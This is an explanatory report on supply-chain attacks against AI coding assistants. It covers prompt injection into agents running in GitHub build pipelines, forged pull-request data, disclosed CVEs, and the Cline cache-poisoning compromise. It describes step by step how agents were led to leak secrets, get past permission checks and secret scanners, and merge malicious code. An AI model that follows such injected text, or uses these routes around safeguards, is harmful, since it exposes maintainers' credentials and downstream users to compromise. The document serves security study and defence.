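# Supply-chain attacks on generative AI tools

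## How AI coding tools reach their users, and where an attacker can enter

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software, services or updates they already trust. The attacker changes something upstream, and normal distribution carries the change to everyone who relies on it. For years the standard examples were two attacks that corrupted software companies' own products, by Russian spies at SolarWinds in 2020 and by North Korean spies at 3CX in 2023. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), guidance from Google's security teams, describes a shift since then to open-source code, the shared packages that anyone may download and build on. Attacks on open-source code take less planning and fewer resources, though defenders also tend to notice them sooner.

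Programmers now write, test and publish much of their software with AI coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor. These assistants work as AI agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading files, running commands and calling online services. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its work over many turns and carries out multi-step plans. An attacker who corrupts an assistant reaches its users. The damage can then pass to downstream users, meaning the people and projects that receive software built with or distributed by a compromised component.

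### From source code to a developer's machine

The makers of an AI coding assistant may publish it both as a command-line program and as an add-on for code editors. They keep its source code in a repository on a hosting site such as GitHub. If the repository is public, strangers can usually report bugs in "issues" and propose changes in "pull requests". Events in the repository, such as the makers accepting a change, start a build pipeline (often called CI, for continuous integration), which is a set of automated jobs that test, build and publish the project. Each job runs on a computer called a runner, which often exists only until the job ends.

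The final job uses a publish token, a secret that lets its holder release a new version of a package or extension. The job uploads the command-line program to a package registry, a public store from which developers' tools download code, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. It uploads the add-on to an extension marketplace, a store of add-ons for code editors, such as the Visual Studio Code Marketplace or Open VSX. A registry can check that a token is valid, but not whether the person using it is authorized to do so.

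Some projects no longer store a token. Instead, their runner proves its identity to the registry and receives a token that expires within minutes, as Vanderlee and Carrera recommend. This leaves little for a thief to steal, but an intruder who already controls the runner can request a new token. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration*, a security vendor's catalogue of recent campaigns, describes a worm (malware that spreads itself) that did this in June 2026.

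Once a release is published, it can reach users without any action on their part. Code editors commonly update extensions in the background, and installing a project also installs the packages it depends on, often in the newest versions its settings allow. Automatic updates bring security fixes to people who would never install them by hand, but they can also deliver a malicious release. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, and released versions that installed a backdoor. Those versions were on npm for three hours at most, yet Google, which blames a North Korean group, had affected customers in at least 13 countries, as Vanderlee and Carrera report. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that a tampered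 copy of the Claude Code extension was in Cursor's own marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026.

Many malicious packages act before the user starts the program. An install script is code inside a package that runs automatically when someone installs it. Honest packages use install scripts to compile a component or fetch a missing file, but an attacker can use them to run code before the user has opened or read the package. Sonatype's *Attacking the Assembly Line*, another vendor's report, found that 53% of the malicious packages analysed in 2025 aimed to compromise developers' environments during installation. In July 2026, npm version 12 turned install scripts off by default. This may not prevent every such attack, because installation can run code in other ways. Phoenix Security describes a June 2026 campaign in which the attacker's code was triggered by a small build-configuration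 file that npm did not class as an install script.

### What the assistant can touch

On the developer's machine, the assistant runs as an ordinary program under the developer's account. Operating systems mostly assign permissions by account, so a command from the assistant has the same permissions as one the developer types. Unless someone restricts it, the assistant can read and change any file the developer can, and run commands in the shell, the machine's text interface. It can also use any credentials stored on the disk, such as a GitHub token or a login for the company's cloud account.

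Many assistants ask before they run a command, and some work inside a sandbox, a walled-off area with limited access. But each approval interrupts the work, so a developer who wants an agent to finish a long job overnight has good reason to loosen these limits. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, notes that operators often give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials to let them complete their tasks.

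A developer's machine holds many credentials worth stealing. Shai-Hulud, a worm that has spread through npm since September 2025, scans 469 locations for them, including cloud settings, build-pipeline tools and the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that some credential thieves now target coding assistants' configuration files, which may hold access keys in plain text, and that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled during the year. The most useful credential for a supply-chain attacker is a publish token. Shai-Hulud uses one developer's token to release poisoned versions of that developer's other packages, then steals more tokens from whoever installs them.

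### Tampered tools and flawed tools

Attacks on this system take two forms. In the first, an attacker tampers with the AI tool before it reaches the user, who receives the attacker's code along with the assistant. In the second, the tool is genuine, but a flaw in it lets an attacker into the software its users build.

A tampered release and a flawed but genuine tool call for different defences. Against a tampered release, the makers withdraw the bad version and replace the stolen secrets, and users try to verify that what they install came from the makers. Verification fails when the attacker publishes through the makers' own pipeline. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes malware that takes tokens from the memory of GitHub's runners, which lets the attackers publish compromised packages that pass automated trust checks. Verification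 doesn't help with a flawed but genuine tool, because the software is what its makers released. Only a change to the software or to its permissions will help.

Flaws and tampered releases are also reported differently. A researcher who finds a flaw normally follows coordinated disclosure, reporting it privately first and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. An authorised body may then assign the flaw a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability. The flaw usually also gets a CVSS score, a standard measure of severity from 0 to 10. Tampered releases mostly fall outside this system, because CVEs describe mistakes in code and malicious code is added deliberately. Phoenix Security found no CVE for any of the 59 campaigns in its catalogue while the attacks were under way, so a company that scanned its software only for known CVEs would have missed all of them.

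One attack can also go in both directions in turn. In the compromise of the assistant Cline, an attacker first hijacked an agent in the build pipeline, and a malicious release followed.

### Prompt injection

Much of the trouble with genuine assistants comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it and words it so that the model treats it as an instruction. A language model receives the makers' standing instructions, then the user's request, then whatever the agent fetches as it works, such as source files, web pages, error messages and bug reports, all in one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to give some parts more weight than others. However, nothing enforces that weighting, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

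Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Engineers reliably fixed this by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no separate channel for data. Training can make a model ignore most injected instructions, but an attacker who fails can reword the text and try again. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers can construct input that produces the specific results they want.

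Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a web page leads an agent to run code. A company asks an agent to book a flight to Berlin and a hotel. The agent searches the web and finds a blog post claiming that one hotel offers a corporate discount through an outside service. It then downloads and runs a programming library that the post suggests. Whoever wrote the post has chosen what software the company runs, without touching the model, the agent's code or the company's servers. An agent picks up some of its dependencies while it works, so nobody can inspect a complete list before release, as they could for a conventional program.

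### Six routes of entry

AI assistants take instructions from project files as well as web pages. A rules file is a text file in a project that an AI assistant reads as standing instructions, such as which coding style to use. A hook is a command that a tool runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Someone who copies a project can copy both along with it. Google says that the North Korean group it blames for the axios attack has exploited such files. Bureau of AI reports in *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* that the group broke into the code repositories of cryptocurrency organisations and altered Claude Code's configuration files there so that the assistant downloaded a backdoor.

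Users also extend their agents with MCP servers and skills written by other people. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a particular task. Chu points out that an agent cannot distinguish a malicious MCP server from a legitimate one, and that a server's descriptions of its tools can contain hidden instructions.

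AI coding agents also choose packages, and they can choose malicious ones. Vanderlee and Carrera mention a cryptocurrency trading project in which an agent co-authored a change that added a malicious package, reportedly uploaded by North Korean attackers. AI models are also downloads, and some model file formats allow code that runs when a program loads the file. JFrog, which sells supply-chain security, documented attacks with malicious AI models, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Software Supply Chain Threats Escalate in 2026*.

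| Route | What the attacker supplies | How it takes effect | State of the AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | An issue, pull request or web page | An agent reads it as an instruction | Genuine |
| Stolen credentials | A release under the publisher's name | Users install it or update to it | Tampered with |
| Project files | A rules file, hook or settings file | The assistant loads it with the project | Genuine |
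| Connectors and skills | An MCP server or a skill | The agent follows its text or runs its code | Genuine, with a hostile add-on |
| Package choice | A package that an agent is likely to pick | The agent adds it to a project | Genuine |
| Model files | A model with code inside the file | A program loads the model | Genuine, with a hostile model |

### The scale in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 8 September 2026 is the best-known recent warning about this problem. According to Coker, Google called AI-assisted coding tools a primary target and said that their rapid adoption had contributed to several large-scale supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026. The reasons Google gave were that developers now use many more open-source components made for AI, including MCP servers, and that they probably look less closely at what they install because they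 work faster.

The supply-chain part of the warning mostly concerns one criminal group, which Google labels UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP. The group used several of the six routes. In March it poisoned LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to reach AI models. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that the group later published altered copies of MCP servers and planted malicious code in repositories that AI coding assistants copy. Its malware also puts files in the hidden project folders that Claude Code and Cursor use. Mitchell adds that some of its configuration files get assistants to run the attackers' scripts. The group sells the AI credentials it collects to other criminals.

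In an account of the warning, Coker reports "several" attacks on coding tools but gives no total. Criminals were managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services, on a single server. One attacker, after breaking into an organisation's cloud, needed "less than six hours" to build and run a credential-theft campaign with an AI chatbot. Both figures relate to how fast criminals work once they are inside, but neither shows how often they get in through an AI tool.

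The nearest thing to a count of supply-chain attacks involving AI tools comes from security vendors, who sell protection against these attacks. Phoenix Security counted 59 supply-chain campaigns of all kinds from June 2024 to June 2026, and at least 14 of them, about a quarter, were delivered through AI agent tooling. The total rose from 14 campaigns in all of 2025 to 37 in the first half of 2026, though Phoenix concedes that it may have seen less of what happened before 2025, which would exaggerate the rise. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Software supply chain report* puts the share of incidents involving AI at about 18%, but that includes attacks in which criminals used AI rather than targeted it.

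Counts of malicious packages are far higher and even less specific to AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, a year when developers downloaded open-source components 9.8 trillion times. JFrog counted about 171,000 on npm alone, according to eSecurity Planet. Sonatype and JFrog are very unlikely to be counting the same thing, since npm accounts for nearly 90% of the open-source malware that a third firm, ReversingLabs, detects. The Open Source Security Foundation, a non-profit body, recorded a 1,444% rise in identified malicious packages from 2024 to 2025. It seems safe to conclude that malicious packages are multiplying, but none of these counts measures how many people have installed one through an AI tool.

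## Public text that hijacks AI agents in build pipelines

Popular open-source projects receive more bug reports and proposed changes than their maintainers can comfortably read, so many now use AI agents to label new issues, spot duplicates, summarise long threads, answer users' questions and review pull requests. These agents run inside the build pipeline, which a GitHub project describes in workflow files. A workflow can call an "action", a ready-made component that someone else maintains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action that starts their coding agent when something happens in the repository, such as a stranger opening an issue. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

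Three conditions together make such an agent dangerous. Its prompt includes text that strangers write in issues and pull requests. It has tools, such as a shell or the ability to edit issues. It can also reach secrets, because the runner holds a token for the repository, a key for the AI service and sometimes cloud or publishing credentials. A stranger can then write an issue that gets the agent to find a secret and post it publicly.

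Removing an agent's tools does not fully protect a workflow, because a later step may act on the agent's answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the repository of OpenAI's Codex. A workflow there puts the title and body of each new issue into a prompt and asks Codex to choose labels. An ordinary script then applies whatever labels come back, using the repository's permissions. A stranger who can manipulate the answer can therefore control which labels the script applies. The worst outcome here is probably a mislabelled bug, but other projects feed agents' answers into more powerful scripts.

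Wang and colleagues also built a program that traces strangers' text through workflow files to an agent's prompt, and from there to anything that acts on the result. They confirmed 496 exploitable flaws in 13,392 workflows, 343 of them previously unknown. The flaws counted as exploitable range from ones that let an attacker post a misleading comment to ones that let an attacker run commands on the runner. They also examined 1,033 actions advertised as AI-assisted and found that only 21 had an explicit check on who could start them. Nearly a third of the 1,033 did not use a language model, so the figure exaggerates the problem somewhat.

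By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only when the person who triggered them has write access to the repository, as Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd*, a report from the security company Aikido. If this check works, it keeps most text from strangers out of the prompt.

### How a stranger could have rewritten Anthropic's action

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw in the check in Anthropic's action. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw to Anthropic in January 2026 and published the details in June.

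The action looks up the account that triggered the workflow. A person needed write access, but a GitHub App, which is an automated account that a developer registers with GitHub, passed whatever its permissions were. Administrators decide which apps to install on their repositories, but any app can open an issue on a public repository without being installed there. An attacker could therefore register an app, install it on their own repository and use its credentials to open an issue on the target.

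The action has two modes. In tag mode, Claude responds when someone mentions it in an issue or comment, and the code also checked that the account belonged to a human. In agent mode, Claude runs a prompt the project wrote in advance, and the code lacked that check.

After getting past the check, an attacker still had to make the model act on the injected text. RyotaK's example is the workflow that sorted new issues in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. Its prompt told Claude to fetch the issue with one tool and allowed it to edit the issue with another. RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message from the fetching tool, with advice on how to try again. Claude treated the fetch as a failure and followed the advice, which led it to run RyotaK's commands.

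Those commands only had to read a file, and Claude Code runs certain read-only commands without asking for approval. The workflow passed in its secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. On Linux, a program can read its own environment variables as though they were a file, so Claude could read the secrets and write them into the issue, where the attacker could collect them.

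The most valuable of these secrets were the credentials that the runner uses to prove its identity. The runner uses them to get a signed statement from GitHub that identifies the workflow and its repository, the same mechanism that some projects use to publish without a stored token. Anthropic's server exchanges that statement for a Claude GitHub App token with permission to change the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Anyone who has the runner's credentials can get such a token.

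The action's own repository ran a similar agent-mode workflow. An attacker could have used the stolen token to put malicious code into the action, and projects that use the action would then have run that code in pipelines that hold their own secrets. A project that had pinned the action to one exact commit would have been safe until its next update. However, Anthropic's examples refer to the action by the label "v1", which anyone with write access to the action's repository can normally point at new code.

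The faulty permission check was an ordinary logic error of a kind that predates AI. Anthropic fixed it within four days by requiring a human account in agent mode too. The model failed later in the attack, when it treated a stranger's text as a message from its own tool. A model that never made this mistake would have stopped the attack even with the check broken, but no such model exists, so the check mattered a great deal.

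### Joining two workflows

RyotaK then found an attack that didn't require an app. Anthropic's published example workflow for sorting issues included a setting that let anyone trigger it. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky and advised using it only where the agent had very limited permissions, such as permission to write to issues. That permission was enough for an attacker to take over a repository.

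The attack combines the issue-sorting workflow with the default workflow that Anthropic's set-up creates, in which Claude responds when a trusted user mentions it. The attacker opens an issue that tricks the sorting agent into including its GitHub token in the summary of its work. At the time, the action published that summary on a public page. The token can't change code, but it can edit other people's issues. The attacker waits for a trusted user to open an issue that mentions Claude, then rewrites the issue before Claude fetches it. The default workflow checks that the issue's author has write access, then starts. Claude reads the attacker's text under the trusted user's name and leaks the identity credentials, which the attacker exchanges for a token that can change code.

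The default workflow had a time-of-check to time-of-use weakness. It verified who had written the issue, but the text could change before Claude read it. The attack also relied on a risky setting that many projects had copied from Anthropic's own example. To succeed, it needed the model to fail once in each workflow.

Anthropic closed this route in stages. It turned off the public summary by default, made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, and removed secrets from the environment of the commands that Claude runs. It also restricted the GitHub command-line tool. The tool's command for viewing an issue accepts a web address, so an injected prompt could make the agent leak a secret by including it in an address on the attacker's server. From February to April 2026, RyotaK repeatedly found bypasses and Anthropic issued further fixes. Meanwhile, on 17 February, an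 attacker exploited a similar configuration at Cline.

Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 on the CVSS scale. RyotaK still advises against letting strangers trigger the action, even with few permissions, and has reported around 50 other ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

### The same weakness in other vendors' agents

Daelman had already described the general pattern in December 2025. Aikido uses the name PromptPwnd for workflows that put strangers' text into the prompt of an agent with powerful tools and tokens. The main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent, where Gemini sorted incoming issues. The agent could comment on and edit issues, and had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. In a private copy of the repository with dummy credentials, Aikido's researchers submitted a complaint about a login button, followed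 by a passage formatted as an addition to the project's instruction file. Gemini followed the instructions in that passage and put the keys into the body of the issue. Google fixed the problem within four days of the report.

Google's workflow passed the issue text through environment variables, a standard precaution that stops strangers' text from running as shell commands. The precaution worked, and no permission check or command parser failed, but the model still read the text and followed it. That was the decisive mistake, and the workflow's permissions determined how much damage it could do. Aikido, which sells a product that detects the problem, also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies have workflows of this type, but it doesn't name them.

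In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that similar attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). Guan called the technique "Comment and Control", a play on "command and control", the term for the servers from which attackers direct malware. The attacker needs no such server here, because they put the instructions in a pull request title, an issue or a comment and receive the stolen keys through GitHub too (Techzine, *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*).

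In the Anthropic case, the action put the pull request's title directly into the prompt and ran Claude without strict limits on its tools. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the injected title made Claude list the runner's secrets and return them as a "security finding", which the action then posted as a comment. GitHub gave Copilot more protection by filtering the agent's environment, scanning its output for secrets and putting a firewall around its network access, but Guan got past all three, according to his account as reposted by ThreatCluster.

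According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub by default doesn't give secrets to workflows that run on pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository that outsiders usually work in. The pull request version of the attack therefore works only if the project has overridden the default or the attacker can already create branches in the main repository. Workflows that respond to issues don't have this protection, which may be why so many of the published attacks start with an issue.

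Microsoft began its own investigation after its threat researchers noticed injection attempts in public repositories. In one attempt, an attacker used a fork of a large documentation project whose AI bot could read files and open pull requests. The attacker asked for "diagnostic telemetry" and led the bot step by step through adding an invisible image tag to a page. The bot found the file and added the tag. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have run a script that sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to find out which injections worked.

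Microsoft's researchers then tested Anthropic's action and found a gap in one of its defences. The action could run shell commands in a sandbox, with secrets removed from their environment. But Claude's tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox, in the main process, where the Anthropic API key was still available. The researchers' prompt described the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key slightly before printing it. These two steps got around both the model's tendency to refuse such requests and GitHub's scanner, which looks for keys in their usual format. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the problem.

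In Microsoft's test, an ordinary isolation bug exposed the key, and the model disclosed it. The model resisted somewhat, so Microsoft needed a compliance review as a cover story, but the model had no reliable way to tell that the review was a pretext.

### Three patches and three ways around them

In August 2026, Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference in the United States. He had tested each agent on its maker's own repository with the default configuration, so the makers couldn't blame users for misconfiguring it. He mainly targeted the harness, the ordinary software that controls the model's tools and permissions.

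*Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) recounts three rounds of work on Claude Code. Anthropic had built 23 checks to detect attempts to get commands past the permission system. Meged found an option in the version-control program Git that the checks treated as harmless text but Git treated as the location of a program to run. This gave him control of the runner. In response, Anthropic removed access to the shell. Meged still reached the secrets by using commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read files.

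After another patch, Meged could still read secrets but needed a new way to send them out. Claude Code has a tool for fetching web pages, which normally needs permission to contact an unfamiliar site. Anthropic had approved some sites in advance, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. Hugging Face counts certain file requests as downloads and displays the totals publicly. An attacker could publish a separate model for each possible character and have the agent fetch the ones that spelled out the secret. The attacker would read the secret from the download counters, without Claude sending it in a message.

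This last flaw became CVE-2026-54316. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the flaw arose because Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face. This exempted every page there from permission prompts, including pages an attacker controlled. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163. Arawa's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a copy of the public record, lists it as medium severity, with a score of 6.0.

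That rating looks low compared with the press coverage. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes critical flaws and lists the CVE next to the finding that outsiders could run commands on Anthropic's runner. But the CVE covers only the leak through the download counters, not the two flaws Meged had found earlier. A company that judged the whole series by this CVE would underestimate its severity.

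Each of the three rounds depended on an ordinary mistake in code that decides what is safe. RyotaK had found similar mistakes earlier. GMO Flatt Security's *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* describes one in which Claude Code blocked a dangerous Git option by its full name but not by the abbreviations Git also accepts. Errors like that don't involve a language model, and a conventional code review could catch them. Prompt injection let attackers in, and the parsing and approval errors then let them control the runner or steal its secrets.

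Meged's attack on Gemini CLI also fits this description. Google had removed the secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process's memory. Google gave the finding the maximum severity score of 10 and changed which inputs Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* links the disclosure to CVE-2026-12537, a flaw in how Gemini CLI handled a project settings file.

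### When a stranger's text becomes a standing instruction

Agents give more weight to a project's rules files than to the text of an issue, so an attacker can gain a lot by moving text from an issue into a rules file. Meged found a way to do this in OpenAI's repository, where a workflow ran Codex twice in the same working folder. In the first run, text in an attacker's issue got Codex to write instructions into AGENTS.md, its rules file. The second run had more privileges and loaded that file as trusted guidance.

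The model followed a stranger's text in the first pass. In the second, it obeyed the project's rules file, as OpenAI designed it to, so the decisive flaw was the folder that both passes shared. OpenAI split the workflow into separate jobs and, according to Underhill, now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Other projects that run an agent in several passes over one folder may have the same problem.

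A pull request can deliver a rules file more directly. Most workflows start by copying the repository's files to the runner, and when a workflow reviews a pull request, the copy often includes the proposed changes. If a stranger's pull request adds a rules file, the agent may load it before reading the rest of the change and treat the stranger's instructions as guidance from the project.

Isbarov and colleagues tested this and other attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. They ran eleven attack scenarios, five times each, against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack. In one case, the attack stole a token that GitHub's standard copying step had stored in a settings file. Two of the rules-file attacks also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face.

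These results apply to fully automatic pipelines. If a maintainer has to approve each run, none of the attacks in the study can succeed unless the maintainer approves a malicious pull request. Isbarov and colleagues changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that it supplied secrets to pull requests from forks, which makes the Google result less representative of a default installation. They report that leading models increasingly resist instructions placed in the text of a pull request. Instructions in rules files get around this resistance because models are supposed to follow those files.

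The study also casts doubt on testing agents in simulators, a common method in which an agent's commands produce made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 attack routes in live runs, where 14 succeeded, and in three simulators. The best simulator missed ten of the 14 and the other two missed all of them, mainly because they didn't reproduce the files and credentials on a real runner. None of the three was designed for build pipelines, but a team that relied on one could wrongly conclude that its pipeline was safe.

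### Forged evidence in a pull request

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the attacker forges some of the information an agent relies on, while the agent continues with the task its user gave it. Most defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from treating data as instructions, but these attacks don't need the model to make that mistake.

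In one attack, a developer asks an agent to review a pull request and merge it if the code is sound. The agent normally reads the description, fetches the changed code with a second tool and examines it. The attacker's description includes a fake record of that fetch, so the agent appears to have already received the code, with a harmless change. The agent reviews the fake change, finds nothing wrong and merges the real one, which contains malicious code.

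Choi and colleagues made this attack work against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. By default, all three ask the user before they merge, but the explanation they show is based on the forged record and makes the merge look safe. A developer who checked the code independently would notice the problem, but developers use the agent to avoid that work. Another attack forged the author's name on an issue comment so that it appeared to contain a maintainer's reply. The developer had asked the agent to apply only fixes suggested by a maintainer, but the agent ran a stranger's command.

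Conventional programs largely avoid this type of forgery by marking special characters in outside text, so that a quotation mark typed by a stranger can't end a field. GitHub's tools do the same when they format data for agents in JSON, a common structured format. But language models read structure approximately. They often treat a marked quotation mark as a real one, and sometimes treat a dollar sign as one too. In tests with GPT-5.2 on JSON data, five kinds of incorrect punctuation fooled the model 35.8% to 43.3% of the time.

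The basic attack on JSON data succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These rates come from short questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment. The study demonstrates the pull request attack only as a proof of concept and gives no success rate for it. The models date from around the end of 2025, and current ones may be more or less vulnerable.

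A further experiment compared forged data with ordinary injected instructions, using GPT-5.2 in simulated office tasks such as email, banking and travel planning. Injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts, even without extra defences, while forged data succeeded in 49.1%. A prompt-injection filter detected none of the 108 forged-data attacks. A second AI model, which checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, let 94 of the attacks through because the actions did match the request. Other defences worked better but made the agent less useful, to varying degrees.

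| Defence | How it works | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | Adds a code to each field name that an attacker can't predict | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | Applies rules about what each tool may do | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | Tracks where data came from and blocks unsafe uses of it | 0% | 36.5% |

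The only defence that stopped every attack also kept the agent from completing most of its ordinary work. Random field names have little downside, but they protect only data with named fields, not free text. In the tests with short questions, Choi and colleagues also tried removing suspicious punctuation from strangers' text. Few attacks on JSON data then succeeded, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need the same punctuation.

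This is the clearest case of model failure among the attacks on build pipelines. GitHub's tools return the correct data and no permission check breaks, but the model misreads it. Better command filters wouldn't help, but barring agents from merging code on their own would limit the damage.

### How often strangers try it

Researchers carried out most of these attacks under controlled conditions. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub itself for attempts. They checked 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for text that agents receive but GitHub hides from human readers. Almost all of the hidden text was in HTML comments, notes in a page's source that browsers don't display.

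Most of the hidden text addressed to AI was harmless. Of 2,281 examples, two thirds were messages that projects had left for their own agents, such as a note that one agent had already claimed a task. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. The harmless messages still carry some risk, because anyone who can comment can imitate them. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 such messages that recorded an approval or a bypassed check.

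The attacks were rare but well aimed. More than half addressed an agent that the project itself ran to sort issues, review code or do other pipeline jobs, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so their writers had evidently studied the workflow. The most common aim, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets. In July 2026, for example, someone reported a plausible bug in Gemini CLI and hid instructions in the report for the agent that detected duplicate issues. The instructions were to disguise the repository token as part of the agent's normal output, in a form that GitHub's log filter wouldn't recognise.

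A more unusual attack targeted a small game bot on the chat service Discord. Its owner let users request features, which a coding agent then built. One user asked for a command that would secretly give that user a million points each time anyone used it, and suggested disguising the code. The attack used no technical trick and relied on the agent treating every request as a specification.

The count of 43 could be too low or too high. It leaves out attacks in visible text, which include some of the most successful demonstrations. But it includes probes that send data to services popular with security researchers, so some of the apparent attackers may have been testing defences. Nakibly and Babo don't report how many attempts succeeded against the real projects.

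Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models acting as the intended targets. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, which is worrying because a project that processes thousands of issues has good reason to choose a cheap model. When they removed the HTML comments first, none of the attacks worked. Removing comments would not have stopped RyotaK's imitation error message or Guan's pull request titles, which were visible on the page.

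## From a hijacked agent to a malicious release: the Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installs. Its makers publish it as an extension for Visual Studio Code and similar editors, a plugin for JetBrains editors and a command-line program on npm. On 17 February 2026, someone released an unauthorised version of the command-line program. A security researcher had already shown that a stranger could steal Cline's publish tokens by opening an issue on GitHub, and someone had tried this three weeks before the release. One step connecting that attempt to the release is still inferred rather than confirmed.

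### An agent that anyone could start

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. They configured Anthropic's GitHub action so that anyone could trigger it, and they gave Claude a shell and tools for writing files and fetching web pages. Cline accepts in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that this amounted to giving every GitHub user shell access.

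The workflow also put each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed this within days and tested it on a copy of the repository. He wrote a title that looked like a tool's error message, much like the one RyotaK used against Anthropic, with an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed in every test. The package contained an install script, so the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it.

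The package's address appeared to belong to Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that anyone can add a commit (a saved change) to a fork of a public repository, and that GitHub then makes the commit available through the original repository's address too. Snyk is a security company that has a partnership with Cline.

### How the build cache led to the publish tokens

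The triage job's GitHub token could edit issues and read the code but not change it, and the job's only other secret was a key for Anthropic's service. The publish tokens belonged to a different workflow, which built and released a test version of Cline every night. The two workflows ran on separate temporary machines but shared a build cache.

A build cache stores files that a project would otherwise have to download or rebuild on every run, such as the packages it depends on. Each entry has a key, which the project usually computes from its list of exact package versions. When a job finds an entry with the key it expects, it unpacks the files into its working folder. In cache poisoning, an attacker stores malicious files under a key that a more privileged job will look for.

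Khan (2024) had explained in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* why GitHub's cache allowed this. GitHub separated cache entries by branch, so all jobs on a project's main branch shared them, whatever their privileges. A job could store an entry under any key, because GitHub's server didn't check how the job had computed it. Unpacking an entry could also overwrite any file in the working folder, including files the entry was not supposed to contain. Khan used the technique to show that an attacker could get the credentials for deploying the websites of Angular, a popular web framework.

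Willison (2026) writes that the triage and nightly workflows used the same cache key. But according to Khan, the attack didn't require the triage workflow to use caching, because GitHub gave every job access to the cache. Maintainers therefore could not have prevented the attack by removing caching from the triage workflow.

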